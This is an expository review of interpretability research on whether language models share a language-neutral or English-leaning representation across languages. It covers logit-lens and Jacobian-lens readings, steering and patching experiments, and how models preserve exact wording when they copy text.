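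All four of Ng's models showed the same three stages, including Qwen and GLM, which he describes as trained mainly on Chinese. He takes this as evidence against a hidden English stage. It does count against the idea that every model converts text to English, but cosine similarity between translations cannot show which language a shared representation is most like. A model could have the same three stages even if its middle layers leaned towards Chinese, as Baichuan-2's do.

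### Changing the shared representation

Similarity scores and the logit lens are correlational, so they don't test whether later layers use what researchers find in the hidden states. Dumas and colleagues criticize earlier work for this limitation. They avoid it in their own word translation experiments by patching hidden states into the model and observing the output.

Those experiments are the best evidence for a language-neutral representation, because the models could use a state averaged over several languages. In another test, a model used such an average to write a definition of a word, not just a one-word translation. The order in which the model works out language and meaning may depend on the task, though. In word translation, it works out the output language first, but Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work on factual questions that found the reverse order. An account with the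 same three fixed stages for every task would therefore be too simple.

Wu and colleagues tested whether English can influence a model that is writing in another language. They subtracted Llama-3's hidden state for "Bad" from its state for "Good" and added the difference at a middle layer while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. They also reversed the direction, and tried both with the Spanish and Chinese words for "good" and "bad". A higher score means a more positive text:

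| Intervention | Spanish texts | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.143 | 0.178 |
| Towards "good", same language | 0.175 | 0.153 |
| Towards "good", English | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| Towards "bad", same language | 0.125 | 0.152 |
| Towards "bad", English | 0.139 | 0.161 |

Steering from English had small effects, though Wu and colleagues call it consistently successful. It changed the scores by 0.001 to 0.017, while the scores typically varied by 0.02 to 0.035 between repeated runs. Steering Chinese texts with the Chinese word for "good" made them more negative.

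Their experiment with code had a much larger effect. Python's `range` function accepts either an end point alone or both a start and an end. In 159 cases where the program gave only the end, the researchers added the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" at layer 17 of Llama-2. At the most effective strength, the model wrote both arguments in 67 percent of cases. This shows that the middle layers' resemblance to these words affects the output. But "start" and "end" are also programmers' names for these arguments, so the model may have learned them as part of Python rather than through English.

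Anthropic has tested a shared representation between languages by asking for opposites. In 2025 it traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku found the opposite of "small" in several languages, as part of a study that, according to *J-Space*, identified multilingual circuits. The 2026 paper returned to this question with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. Before applying the final matrix, this lens multiplies the hidden state by a matrix Jₗ, which approximates the effect of all the later layers:

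p = softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The researchers obtained Jₗ by measuring how a small change in the state at layer *l* affects the final state at the same and later positions, and averaging this over 1,000 texts. The method also gives each token a direction in the hidden state, so researchers can swap one word for another without changing the rest of the state.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When the researchers replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

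This is the strongest evidence that the shared representation leans towards English, since changing a direction defined by an English word changed a Chinese answer. It doesn't prove that the model had first formed the English word, because the directions for "big" and its Chinese equivalent may overlap. Both words express the same concept, so changing one direction would also change the other. The result is also a single example, and such swaps often fail. When Anthropic exchanged countries, animals, months or numbers in 16 kinds of English prompt, the intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong.

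### Tasks that bypass the shared representation

The same study provides the best case for several partly separate mechanisms. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text did not name, and exchanged the direction for that language's name with another, such as "Spanish" with "French". The effect depended on the task:

| Task after a Spanish passage | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
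|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the questions changed almost every time, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The model evidently does not need the direction for "Spanish" to continue writing in Spanish, although the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage still contained intact information about its language, which the model could attend to when continuing the text.

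In a broader experiment, the researchers deleted the ten most active word directions at each position in the middle layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at translating and decoding shift ciphers, falling well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its ability to answer questions by extracting a phrase from a text hardly changed, even when the deletion covered the most layers. The deletion also had little effect on how well it judged the sentiment of a text or whether a sentence was grammatical.

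Translation and decoding therefore seem to rely on the same readable concepts in the middle layers, while copying a phrase does not. This fits Anthropic's finding that these directions account for at most 10 percent of the variation in hidden states. However, some of the difference could come from output length, since a longer text offers more opportunities for error. Translation requires more writing than extracting a short answer, and the model also got worse at writing summaries and sonnets. A fairer comparison would test the model on copying and translating the same sentences.

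### How the exact wording survives

Copying is hard to explain if the middle layers hold only meaning. "The cat sleeps on the sofa" and "The cat is asleep on the couch" can have the same meaning. If both led to the same internal state and the model wrote from that state alone, it would produce the same sentence for both, and at least one copy would be wrong. The difference between "cat" and "CAT" would also be lost. Models can even copy a random sequence of tokens, which has no meaning to preserve.

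One solution is for the hidden state to hold meaning and form side by side. Dumas and colleagues describe such a state as the sum of two parts, one for the concept and one for the language, which a model can change independently. Suppose the first two numbers of a state represent the meaning and the last two the form:

| Text | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| "The cat sleeps." in English | (3, 4, 1, 0) |
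| The same sentence in French | (3, 4, 0, 1) |
| "It rains in Lyon." in English | (4, −3, 1, 0) |

The first two states have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or 0.96, while the two English sentences have a similarity of 1/26, or 0.04. By Ng's measure, content dominates completely. But the language is still encoded without loss in the last two numbers, and a later layer can read them. So high similarity between translations is not evidence that the model has discarded the form.

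Models do keep information about the exact form of a text. Anthropic gave Claude passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue them. To break its own lines at the right place, the model must represent how many characters a line contains, which depends on the exact text and not on its meaning. Claude broke the lines correctly, but no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties at every position, the line breaks stayed where they were. When they asked for the width instead, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model had the count in both cases, but it used a form visible in the lens only when the question required it.

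The model's internal state also retains spelling, or at least recovers it. When LLaMA3-8B had to spell a token, Hiraoka and Inui could identify the token's letters almost perfectly from the model's higher layers. In that task, the state held more than the word's meaning before the model produced its output.

The model could also look up the original tokens again. Attention heads in late layers can read from the positions of the source text, so the exact wording does not have to pass through a summary of the meaning. The token heads that Feucht and colleagues identified could do this, since many of them are in late layers. When the researchers removed such heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it should have copied, as one would expect if it kept the meaning but lost some of its access to the exact words.

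The readable content of a model's middle layers may have little to do with the text it is copying. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, and sometimes "lemon". It showed "edly", the token that completes the word, only in the last layers. The lens may have missed a representation of "edly" elsewhere in the state, so this doesn't settle whether the model represented the token all along or retrieved it late.

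The two routes can also operate at the same time. In one task, Wendler and colleagues had Llama-2 simply repeat a word. With German, French and Russian words, the English equivalent still became readable before the word itself, although the answer was already in the prompt. With Chinese words, the Chinese token rose together with the English one. The model can evidently represent a word's meaning while repeating it. The logit lens cannot show whether that representation contributes to the copy. Ablations by Feucht and colleagues suggest that in Llama-2-7b it can, but that the model can also copy a familiar word without it.
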